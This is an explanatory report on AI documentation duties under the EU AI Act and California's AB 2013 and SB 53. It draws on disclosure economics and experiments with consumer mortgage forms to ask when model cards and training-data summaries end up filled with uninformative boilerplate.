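# Does the record of consumer disclosure forms predict uninformative AI model cards and system cards?

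## Mandated disclosure and the AI documentation duties

Mandated disclosure is a legal requirement that one party give specified information to another party or to the public. Lenders must state the cost of a loan, banks must explain what they do with customers' data, and listed companies must describe their main risks to investors. The European Union began applying such requirements to developers of AI models in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026. These developers must now give regulators, business customers or the public a written account of what a model is for, what went into its training and, in some cases, how it performed in safety tests.

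A firm can complete a form of this kind without informing anyone. In 2009, US federal regulators issued a model form for bank privacy notices that includes an answer to the question of how the bank protects personal information. The answer says that the bank uses security measures that comply with federal law, including computer safeguards and secured buildings. This is true of nearly every US bank, so it doesn't help customers choose between them. The AI counterpart is the model card, a document describing an AI model's intended uses, test results, training data and limits. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, offers developers a model card template whose recommendations field already contains a sentence saying that users should be made aware of the model's risks, biases and limitations. A developer can complete the field by leaving that sentence in place, even though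 it applies equally well to a speech recogniser and a chatbot.

Both sentences are boilerplate, meaning text that would read the same for many products or firms. The forms that contain them are templates, which have fixed headings or fields but are not themselves boilerplate. The same bank notice has a table in which the bank answers yes or no to questions such as whether it shares data for marketing or with its affiliates, and the answers differ from bank to bank. How informative a form is depends on what the firm writes in each field and whether the field leaves room for anything specific.

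Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It was to be a short document accompanying each trained model, with nine headings that ran from model details to caveats. The paper emphasized test results broken down by group, so that a buyer could see whether, for example, a face classifier made more mistakes on older women than on young men. No law required these cards. The largest developers later began publishing system cards, which are longer documents that describe a model as released, with its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. From here on, "documentation duty" means a legal obligation on an AI developer to write, keep or publish a document of this kind.

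### Ways to comply without informing

*Non-filing* is leaving out the required document or one of its fields. It can pass for compliance when a firm publishes something under the right title but skips the awkward fields. *Generic filling* is answering every field with boilerplate, which completes the form but tells the reader nothing specific. *Selective disclosure* is giving specific, true facts and omitting the unfavourable ones. For example, a card might report the benchmarks on which a model leads but not the safety test it failed. *False disclosure* is giving specific facts that are wrong.

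Those four concern a document when it is first published. *Silent revision* happens afterward, when a firm changes a published commitment but leaves that change out of its list of changes. It matters most for safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. A reader who relied on last year's version has no reason to check a commitment again if the list omits the change to it.

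*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) contrasts "good faith" documents, which have every field filled and show signs of real effort, with "bad faith" ones, which have blank fields or unclear and unhelpful answers. That contrast works for scoring documents, but when judging a law it helps to separate blank fields from uninformative answers, because the remedies differ. A fine for a missing document gives a firm a reason to publish something, and boilerplate is the easiest thing to publish.

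False disclosure needs yet another kind of remedy, because the text alone will not expose it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that a trained model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, so an outsider who questions the model cannot reliably tell whether the passage was in the training data. Questioning the model also cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. Somebody has to inspect the data itself, or hear from a supplier or employee who knows.

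### The duties as of December 2026

The laws differ a good deal in who gets to read the document, which affects how far experience with consumer forms can apply to them.

| Document | Reader | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file on a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
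| EU information for system builders (Article 53, Annex XII) | Firms that build the model into their own systems | European Commission | As above | As above |
| EU training-content summary (Article 53) | The public | European Commission | As above | As above |
| EU high-risk file (Article 11, Annex IV) | National authorities and certifying bodies | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; for smaller firms, whichever is lower | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
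| California AB 2013 training-data documentation | The public | None named in the act | None stated in the act | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 safety framework and transparency report | The public | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their products. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, each provider must write three documents and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

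The longest of the documents is a technical file for regulators. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, it must include at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also cover the training process, the reasons for the main design choices, computing power and energy consumption. For data, it must give the type and provenance, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained and selected them and checked for unsuitable sources and bias. For models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable and far-reaching models, the file must also include evaluation strategies and results, an account of adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where applicable, the system architecture.

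Many of these entries require a number or a name, which boilerplate cannot supply. But Annex XI requires the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate. The file stays with the provider until the AI Office (the Commission's unit for the Act) or a national authority requests it, and Article 53 applies confidentiality rules to whatever the authorities obtain. Outside researchers therefore cannot audit these files, so public evidence on how firms comply has to come from other documents.

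Firms that build on the model receive a shorter document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* keeps the general description and the type and provenance of the training data, and adds practical details such as software versions and the maximum size of inputs. It drops computing power, energy use and the reasons for design choices, and has no entry for test results or known weaknesses. Article 53 addresses this with a general requirement that the document give system builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A provider can still complete every annex entry truthfully without mentioning a failed test, even though the general requirement forbids such selective disclosure.

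Only the third document, the training-content summary, is public. The Act requires this summary of training data for general-purpose models, and providers write it on an official template. The AI Office published the template on 24 July 2025, and Blankvoort and colleagues describe it as a six-page word-processor file in three sections. In one section, the provider identifies itself and the model and lists the broad kinds of training data. Another covers each type of source: public datasets, private datasets, material crawled or scraped from the web, user data, synthetic (computer-generated) data and anything else. In the last, the provider explains how it dealt with limits on text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

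It is unclear how much detail the summary must contain. Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", while a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says the summary should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". The AI Office added a 34-paragraph explanatory notice, in which it also weighs the provider's need for confidentiality against the interests of people who may want to enforce copyright or data-protection rights. Blankvoort and colleagues observe that neither the notice nor the accompanying guidelines explain how such a person could tell an adequate summary from an inadequate one. A summary with every field completed in vague terms would therefore be open to challenge, but nobody could cite a fixed standard that it had failed to meet.

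Providers of open-source models are exempt from the technical file and the document for system builders if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use. They still need the summary and the copyright policy, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Providers can also take a voluntary route, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, a template that combines the items of both annexes and marks each one as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists, and a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. However, the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*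 (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, state that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so completing the form does not guarantee compliance. A harmonised standard would give that presumption, to the extent that it covered the duty.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it may fine a provider who intentionally or negligently infringes them up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers. The same article also allows fines for failing to answer the Commission's requests or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". On that wording, true but partial answers to the Commission carry the same risk as false ones. When setting the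 fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it reserves fines and orders to withdraw a model for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the official text. In December 2026, a missing summary therefore counts as non-filing for a model released in 2026 but has no legal significance for one released in 2024.

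### The high-risk file

A separate part of the AI Act covers systems in sensitive uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring, exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before such a system goes on sale. This file must demonstrate to national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law, that the system meets the Act's requirements.

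The European Commission's *Annex IV* comes closer than any other legal document to what Mitchell and colleagues proposed. It requires providers to describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is intended to be used, as well as foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination. Providers must also explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system, and include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It is difficult to fill a file with generic text when it must include a signed test report, and a named person is exposed to blame if the disclosure is false.

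These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but standards and national authorities were late, and the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law (Annex I), the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a provider may keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

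The European Union's amending regulation also lets small and medium-sized firms, and the "small mid-caps" just above them in size, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. But the regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans to monitor a system after sale. Guidance with a voluntary template is to replace it by 2 September 2027, so that firms can tailor the plan to their organisation. The legislators seem to have wanted both the efficiency of a fixed form and the flexibility of free text. A fixed form makes documents easier to compare, but it also makes it easier to reuse stock answers.

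Penalties resemble those for general-purpose models. Member states set the rules, with fines for breaches of a provider's duties capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's penalty provisions before the amendment. National authorities handle most enforcement. With some exceptions, the AI Office takes over where one corporate group provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a firm to hand over information or submit to an inspection.

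### California

California has two statutes on AI transparency, which otherwise have little in common. One, AB 2013, covers training data. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* requires the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation about its training data on the developer's website before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. The duty applies to any system released since 1 January 2022, free or paid, with no size threshold. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning.

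The core of the documentation is "a high-level summary" of the datasets. According to Shen and colleagues, it must cover the sources of the data and the purpose each serves, the number of data points, the use of synthetic data, cleaning and other processing, and how and when collection took place. The developer must also state whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material and whether it bought or licensed the data. A disclosure can be uninformative because of the question as well as the answer. Practically every large language model is trained on some copyrighted material, so a developer can answer that question honestly and in full without distinguishing its model from any other.

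AB 2013 gives regulators little basis for enforcement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the act does not define "high-level", contains no compliance mechanism and does not address trade secrets. An official acting against an empty summary would have to use a general statute, such as California's unfair competition law, and would first have to argue about what "high-level" means.

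SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to far fewer firms and requires more of them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change these definitions.

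Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the basic contents: the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of these items can only be answered specifically, but few of the answers would tell a reader much about risk. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve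 the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a developer can meet the transparency report requirement by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". This spares developers from writing a separate report and gives legal force to a type of document they invented themselves. It also lets them choose the format. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the act contains no template, and the word "summaries" is its only guide to how much a large developer must write about its tests.

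The act is stricter about untrue statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their safety framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it applies to at least some selective disclosure, such as a claim of successful safety testing that omits a serious failure. But it is limited to these subjects, so it would not ordinarily cover a flattering account of a model's accuracy in medical advice. Developers can also use boilerplate with little risk of violating the ban, since a sentence that commits them to nothing is seldom false.

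A developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must then describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, but the rule does not cover facts that the developer never wrote down.

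SB 53 also makes silent revision harder. Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from the developer's own internal use. They must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material modification, publish the new version with a justification. A developer could still justify one change and not mention another, or decide that a change is not material, but it would be answerable under the statute for doing so. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk, by default every three months, but these summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

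Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the penalty. It depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, whether the developer fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or breaches its own framework. A smaller frontier developer that publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law without incurring this fine. For the smallest firm that counts as large, the maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

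New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large frontier developers from 1 January 2027. Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers.

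## Theory: why a form can be completed without informing anyone

Under some conditions, sellers will disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Economists call the argument for this *unravelling*, because sellers stop concealing quality one at a time. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set it out. The argument depends on several assumptions, and a form full of boilerplate undermines one of them.

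### Unravelling

Suppose a product can be of high, medium or low quality, worth $300, $200 and $100 to buyers, and that the three are equally common. Each seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free, but buyers cannot see it for themselves. If all sellers stay silent, buyers offer the average value, $200. Silence then breaks down in three steps:

1. A high-quality seller can get $300 instead of $200 by proving its quality, so it does.
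2. Buyers realise that any seller still silent has a medium or low-quality product, and they cut their offer to $150. A medium-quality seller can now gain $50 by disclosing, so it does too.
3. Only low-quality sellers are still silent. Buyers work this out and offer $100, so silence no longer hides anything.

Grossman shows that the result does not need competition. In one example, a monopolist sells closed boxes that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. Because buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the true number. Buyers can reason this way without any past experience with the seller.

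If this argument held everywhere, a ban on lying would be enough and disclosure laws would be unnecessary. It rests on four assumptions:

- **Sellers tell the truth.** Either buyers can check claims or the law deters false ones. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* ties the result to antifraud laws strong enough to confine sellers to truthful statements.
- **Disclosure is cheap.** A seller that pays heavily for disclosing, in money or in legal risk, may prefer silence even when its product is good.
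- **Sellers have the information, and buyers know that they have it.** *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, lists this condition. If a developer might never have run a safety test, a missing result could mean ignorance instead of bad news.
- **Readers notice silence and think the worst of it.** Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

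The last assumption is doubtful even when a seller says nothing. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) reports a field experiment with 12,301 job applications, some of which left out the applicant's degree class. The results do not support unravelling theory. The reader's task is even harder when the seller provides boilerplate instead of saying nothing.

Grossman treats a disclosure as a set of possible qualities named by the seller, which must include the product's true quality. If the seller names every possible quality, Grossman counts this as no disclosure. That is close to a formal definition of boilerplate. A perfectly rational buyer would react to it exactly as to a blank field. But while anyone can see that a field is blank, a reader can recognise boilerplate only by knowing what other firms wrote or what a specific answer would have looked like. A bank customer who reads one privacy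 notice cannot tell that nearly every other bank describes its security in the same words.

Suppose a law now requires every seller in the example to fill in a field on quality. The low-quality seller writes that each unit passes through a rigorous quality process. If buyers take this for an ordinary answer and pay the average price, the seller gets $200 instead of $100. If half the buyers see through it and pay only $100, the seller still averages $150, $50 more than an honest answer would bring. High-quality sellers still disclose, since they can get $300 with proof, but the worst sellers no longer stand out. A law enforced only against blank fields can therefore leave buyers worse informed than no law, if buyers would have noticed which sellers left the field blank.

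Some claims are too vague to test, such as Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Best" has no definite meaning, and a full account of the doctor's contribution to ulcer research would take years of medical training to follow. Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss does not need to explain past cases, because the client can observe the outcome. A firm buying an AI model could ask for similar terms on something it can measure after the sale, such as the model's error rate on the firm's documents. Members of the public who read a disclosure on a website have no contract in which to ask for such terms.

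Readers' limited attention causes a different problem, selective disclosure. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has more facts about a product than the buyer can absorb, so he reports the most favourable ones. He does this even though the buyer is fully sceptical and assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. If a developer runs ten safety tests and reports the best four results, the lowest of which is 80%, a careful reader can infer that the other six were 80% or less, but not whether they were 79% or 5%. A template can help by naming the tests, because the developer then no longer chooses which results to report.

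### When statements cost nothing and nobody can check them

Unravelling applies to claims that somebody can verify. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that nobody can verify and that affect the speaker only through the listener's reaction. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. A stated parameter count is near the verifiable end, since an inspector with access to the model can check it, while an assurance that the developer chose its training data responsibly is near the cheap-talk end.

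*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when such statements can be believed. A company called Rayco must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. In one version, Sally is happiest in the job that matches her ability, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. In another, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then make the same claim whether or not she was able, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and makes the same decision it would have made without it.

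A developer trying to sell a model is usually closer to the second Sally. It wants buyers to think the model is safe and accurate whether or not it is. But its interests are sometimes less opposed to the reader's, because a customer who uses a model for the wrong task may complain or leave.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate only somewhat. The speaker then reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose that a model has a true safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and that its developer wants readers to believe a score 10 points too high. If readers accepted exact scores, every developer would add 10. If readers subtracted 10 to compensate, developers would add 20, so no exact score can be credible.

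Broad ranges can be credible even when the speaker wants to exaggerate. Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) give the condition for a standard version of the model, in which both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. If the speaker wants to exaggerate by *b*, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* at 10 points, the difference is 40, so a 100-point scale splits into "low", from 0 to 30, and "high", from 30 to 100. Readers assume the midpoint of the range they are told, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer whose true score is 30 would like them to believe 40, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. Developers below 30 prefer "low", because "high" would exaggerate more than they want.

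With *b* at 5 points, the same rule allows three ranges, about 13, 33 and 53 points wide. At 25 points or more, the only range left covers the whole scale, so readers learn nothing from the statement. Vague wording may therefore be the most informative that readers could believe. A regulator that demands an exact figure in a field nobody can check will get a figure, but readers will have no better reason to trust it.

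A seller that only wants a sale can still inform the buyer if it has two goods and does not care which one the buyer takes. In another of Wolitzky's examples, such a seller can credibly say which good is better because it would gain nothing by naming the wrong one. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves the buyer better off. A developer may likewise be credible about which of its models writes better code, even if its general assurances of quality are worthless. On this reasoning, developers would give more informative answers in fields on intended use than in fields on overall safety.

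Wolitzky also notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium. The listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to make the words match the facts, and the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when the two sides share a language and have similar interests, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead. Milgrom rejects a similar outcome for sales encounters, arguing that a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. But both arguments leave out the time it takes to read. A customer who has read ten empty privacy notices can reasonably skip the eleventh, and a bank whose customers skip its notice gains little from writing a better one.

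### Obfuscation

Firms can also supply real facts in a form that makes them hard to use. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) defines obfuscation as practices that frustrate consumers' searches or make those searches less damaging to firms. Ellison and Ellison studied retailers on Pricewatch, a price-comparison site for computer parts, using a year of hourly prices and one firm's sales and cost data. They estimated that a 1% rise in the price of the firm's cheapest memory modules would cut their sales by roughly 20% or more. Sellers whose customers are this sensitive to price have a strong reason to make prices harder to compare.

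Pricewatch and its retailers fought for a long time over how to disclose the cost of shipping. The site at first sorted products by item price alone, and it became common for retailers to list a memory module for $1 and add a $40 shipping fee at checkout. Pricewatch then required every retailer to offer ground shipping for no more than $11 and added a column for the charge. Some retailers left the column blank, and others entered a range. One stated on its own site that orders with standard shipping had lower priority for packing and might take two weeks to arrive. Later, Pricewatch made the charge compulsory to list and sorted products by total price. This seemed to work, at least for customers who were happy with ground shipping.

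Ellison and Ellison found an average markup of about 12% on the firm's memory modules, while a simple calculation from the price sensitivity of the cheapest ones would have predicted 3% to 6%. Poorly informed customers only partly explain the difference. The firm also used low prices to attract customers and then sold many of them better modules at higher margins, a practice that can raise profits even when customers correctly anticipate every price.

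Unlike boilerplate, obfuscated text can be full of specific facts. If a developer reports a failed safety test on page 150 of a system card but leaves it out of the summary, a search for stock phrases won't detect the omission. The shipping contest also suggests a remedy that goes beyond the form's wording. Pricewatch required a number and then used it to rank retailers, so a blank or a range no longer served their purpose.

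### Symbolic compliance

An uninformative answer need not be the calculated choice that the economic models assume. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) describes many disclosers as people who see disclosure as an interruption to their main work and may obey the letter of the rule but not its spirit. One unit of a university hospital used a single consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before treatment. Firms that choose their own words also tend to describe themselves favorably. When health plans had to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect doctors' decisions, and they more often said that the incentives rewarded better care.

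The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a broader explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as offices, plans and written procedures, partly because outsiders expect them to. These structures may have little connection with the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so organisations tend to avoid inspection and rely on a general assumption that everyone is acting in good faith. A document can therefore meet outsiders' expectations even if nobody reads it.

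Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied this idea to how US employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination but left unclear what compliance required. Employers adopted visible measures such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they signalled attention to the law whether or not they changed how managers treated people. Judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance, sometimes without examining whether they worked, so the regulated firms helped decide what the law meant in practice.

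AI developers could similarly shape what counts as compliance, because SB 53 accepts formats that developers devised themselves and the EU has not settled how detailed a training-content summary must be. If the first documents from large developers are vague and officials accept them, later developers can point to them as the normal way to comply. The resemblance to Edelman's cases does not show that this will happen. Officials can reject the early documents, and would find that easier before the practice settles.

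Decoupling also predicts that when a firm changes its safety framework, the unfavourable changes will be harder to see than the favourable ones. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compares decoupling with Diane Vaughan's account of structural secrecy, in which specialisation prevents any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. Structural secrecy alone would leave gaps in a firm's list of changes, but no particular tendency to omit the unfavourable ones. Zhu found the pattern that decoupling predicts in AI developers' frameworks. Deliberate concealment could produce the same pattern, so the finding does not settle what the people who wrote the lists intended.

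### A firm's choice between a specific and a generic answer

A simple calculation brings these ideas together. Let *L* be the liability that a firm expects a specific answer to add. Naming a dataset might help a copyright owner to sue, for example. Let *p* be the probability that an official catches a generic answer and treats it as a violation, and let *F* be the fine. If the firm cares only about expected cost, it writes the generic answer when

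*pF* < *L*.

With *L* at $200,000 and *F* at $1 million, the two costs are equal when *p* is 20%. Below that, the generic answer is cheaper. With *F* at $2,500, the generic answer is cheaper even if the firm is certain to be caught, because it would pay $2,500 to avoid $200,000. These figures are illustrative. Some laws set fines per violation, so the total also depends on the number of violations. If a generic answer counted as one violation for each of 80 affected customers, fines of $2,500 each would total $200,000, and the two costs would be equal if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, it would take 400 violations to make them equal.

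If the authority can also force the firm to replace the generic answer with a specific one, a firm that is caught pays the fine and takes on the liability, so its expected cost is *p*(*F* + *L*). With the $1 million fine, the detection probability above which a specific answer is cheaper falls from 20% to about 17%. With the $2,500 fine, it is about 99%. A power to demand corrections can therefore make a small fine effective, but only if officials examine almost every document, and even then a firm may gain from delaying the specific answer.

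The probability *p* depends on an official opening the document, recognising the answer as generic, and being willing to call it a violation. Boilerplate makes recognition harder, and an undefined standard such as "high-level summary" makes officials less willing to act. Symbolic compliance lowers *p* further, because an official who accepts a completed form as compliance will not look for empty answers in it. Raising the maximum fine then has little effect. If *p* is 0.1%, a $15 million fine adds only $15,000 to the expected cost of a generic answer.

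Private lawsuits may not add much pressure either. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most failures to disclose do not injure anyone enough to provoke a suit. They say that patients seldom sue over informed consent except as part of a malpractice claim, rarely win on it, and receive modest damages when they do.

Laws against false statements affect the other side of the inequality. Unravelling depends on these laws, because buyers cannot trust the claims of a seller that is free to lie. But tougher penalties for false statements raise *L*, because a specific answer can turn out to be wrong. A law that punishes false answers severely and ignores empty ones gives a cautious lawyer reason to delete the details. An exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes, like the one in SB 53, reduces this effect.

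Customers can change the result without officials acting. If *B* is the profit that a firm expects to lose by giving a generic answer, it will give that answer only when *pF* + *B* is less than *L*. Suppose *L* is still $200,000 and *F* is $1 million. If the firm expects to lose $150,000 in profit, the threshold for *p* drops from 20% to 5%. If it expects to lose more than $200,000, it has reason to answer specifically even without a fine.

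### When the consumer record should carry over

The failures of consumer forms are a good guide to AI documents where the same incentives are present. Four circumstances matter most.

| Circumstance | Consumer record should carry over | Consumer record should not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Official checks | Officials check that the document exists and has no blank fields | A regulator can demand the underlying records and compares them with the document |
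| Liability | Specific answers help people to sue or fine the firm | Specific answers add little risk, for example because they stay confidential |
| Readers | Readers cannot tell a generic answer from a specific one | Expert readers know what the developer could have written |
| Lost business | No customer leaves over an empty form | Large buyers refuse to purchase without real answers |

These circumstances can have opposing effects. A publisher's lawyer who reads a training-content summary will have the expertise to notice a vague entry, which raises the chance of a complaint. But the lawyer may also use a specific entry as evidence in a lawsuit, which raises *L*. Expert readers should therefore improve documents most when they are customers or researchers with no claim against the developer. They also need some influence over the developer's sales, its reputation or the regulator's decisions.

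Among the legal duties, California's AB 2013 comes closest to the conditions of a consumer form. Its readers are the public, it names no enforcer, and it includes a question about copyrighted data that could help a plaintiff if answered in detail. The EU training-content summary is also public and carries the same copyright risk, but the European Commission can fine a developer over it. The EU document for firms that build on a model has readers with technical staff, and a large customer can ask for missing facts before signing a contract. A small firm that depends on one developer's model has much less leverage. The EU technical file has the best conditions for specific answers, since the AI Office can demand it and must keep it confidential, but that advantage depends on the office asking for files and checking them against the developer's records.

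## Experiments on readers and writers of disclosures

Whether a firm gains from an empty answer depends on how readers react, and theory cannot settle how they will. Experiments can help because the researcher knows the facts behind each disclosure and can show different versions to different people. Researchers have tested mortgage forms, privacy notices and supply-chain statements this way, and have also paid people to play the part of the firm.

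### Mortgage forms

In late 2005, the US Federal Trade Commission tested whether borrowers could find the costs of a loan on the forms that lenders had to give them. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo 2007) reports the results for 819 people in 12 places who had recently taken out a mortgage, about half of them from subprime lenders. Each participant saw forms for two invented loans and answered questions about them, such as how much cash was due at closing and which loan cost less. Half used the forms then required by federal law, plus some information that many lenders added voluntarily. The other half used a three-page form that the researchers had designed from scratch, with all the key costs on the first page.

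People with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, and people with the new form 80%. The share of participants who got at least 70% of the answers right rose from 29% to 80%. Some costs became much easier to find than others:

| What participants failed to identify | Existing forms | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
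| Penalty for refinancing after two years | 68% | 44% |
| Amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Large final ("balloon") payment | 30% | 30% |

The penalty for early repayment is the closest this test comes to comparing boilerplate with a specific answer. The existing form said only that the borrower "may" have to pay one, which would be true of many mortgages. The new form stated whether the loan carried a penalty, how large it was and when it applied. The researchers also changed many other things, so the improvement can't be credited to that wording alone.

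Some readers missed even a prominent, specific fact. The sample form printed in the report shows a final payment of $190,568 on its first page, yet 30% of the people using the new design failed to identify the balloon payment in their test loan, the same share as with the old forms.

Prime borrowers also struggled with the existing forms, answering 62.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for subprime borrowers. The new form raised scores by 22 percentage points for complicated loans and 16 for simple ones.

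Participants took the test in a quiet room, whereas real borrowers face a stack of other papers, the time pressure of a closing and sometimes a lender who wants to hide the costs. Lacko and Pappalardo therefore suspect that the problems are worse in practice, although people with their homes at stake also have more reason to read carefully. The test measured whether people could find and compare facts when asked, but not whether they went on to choose cheaper loans.

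### Privacy notices

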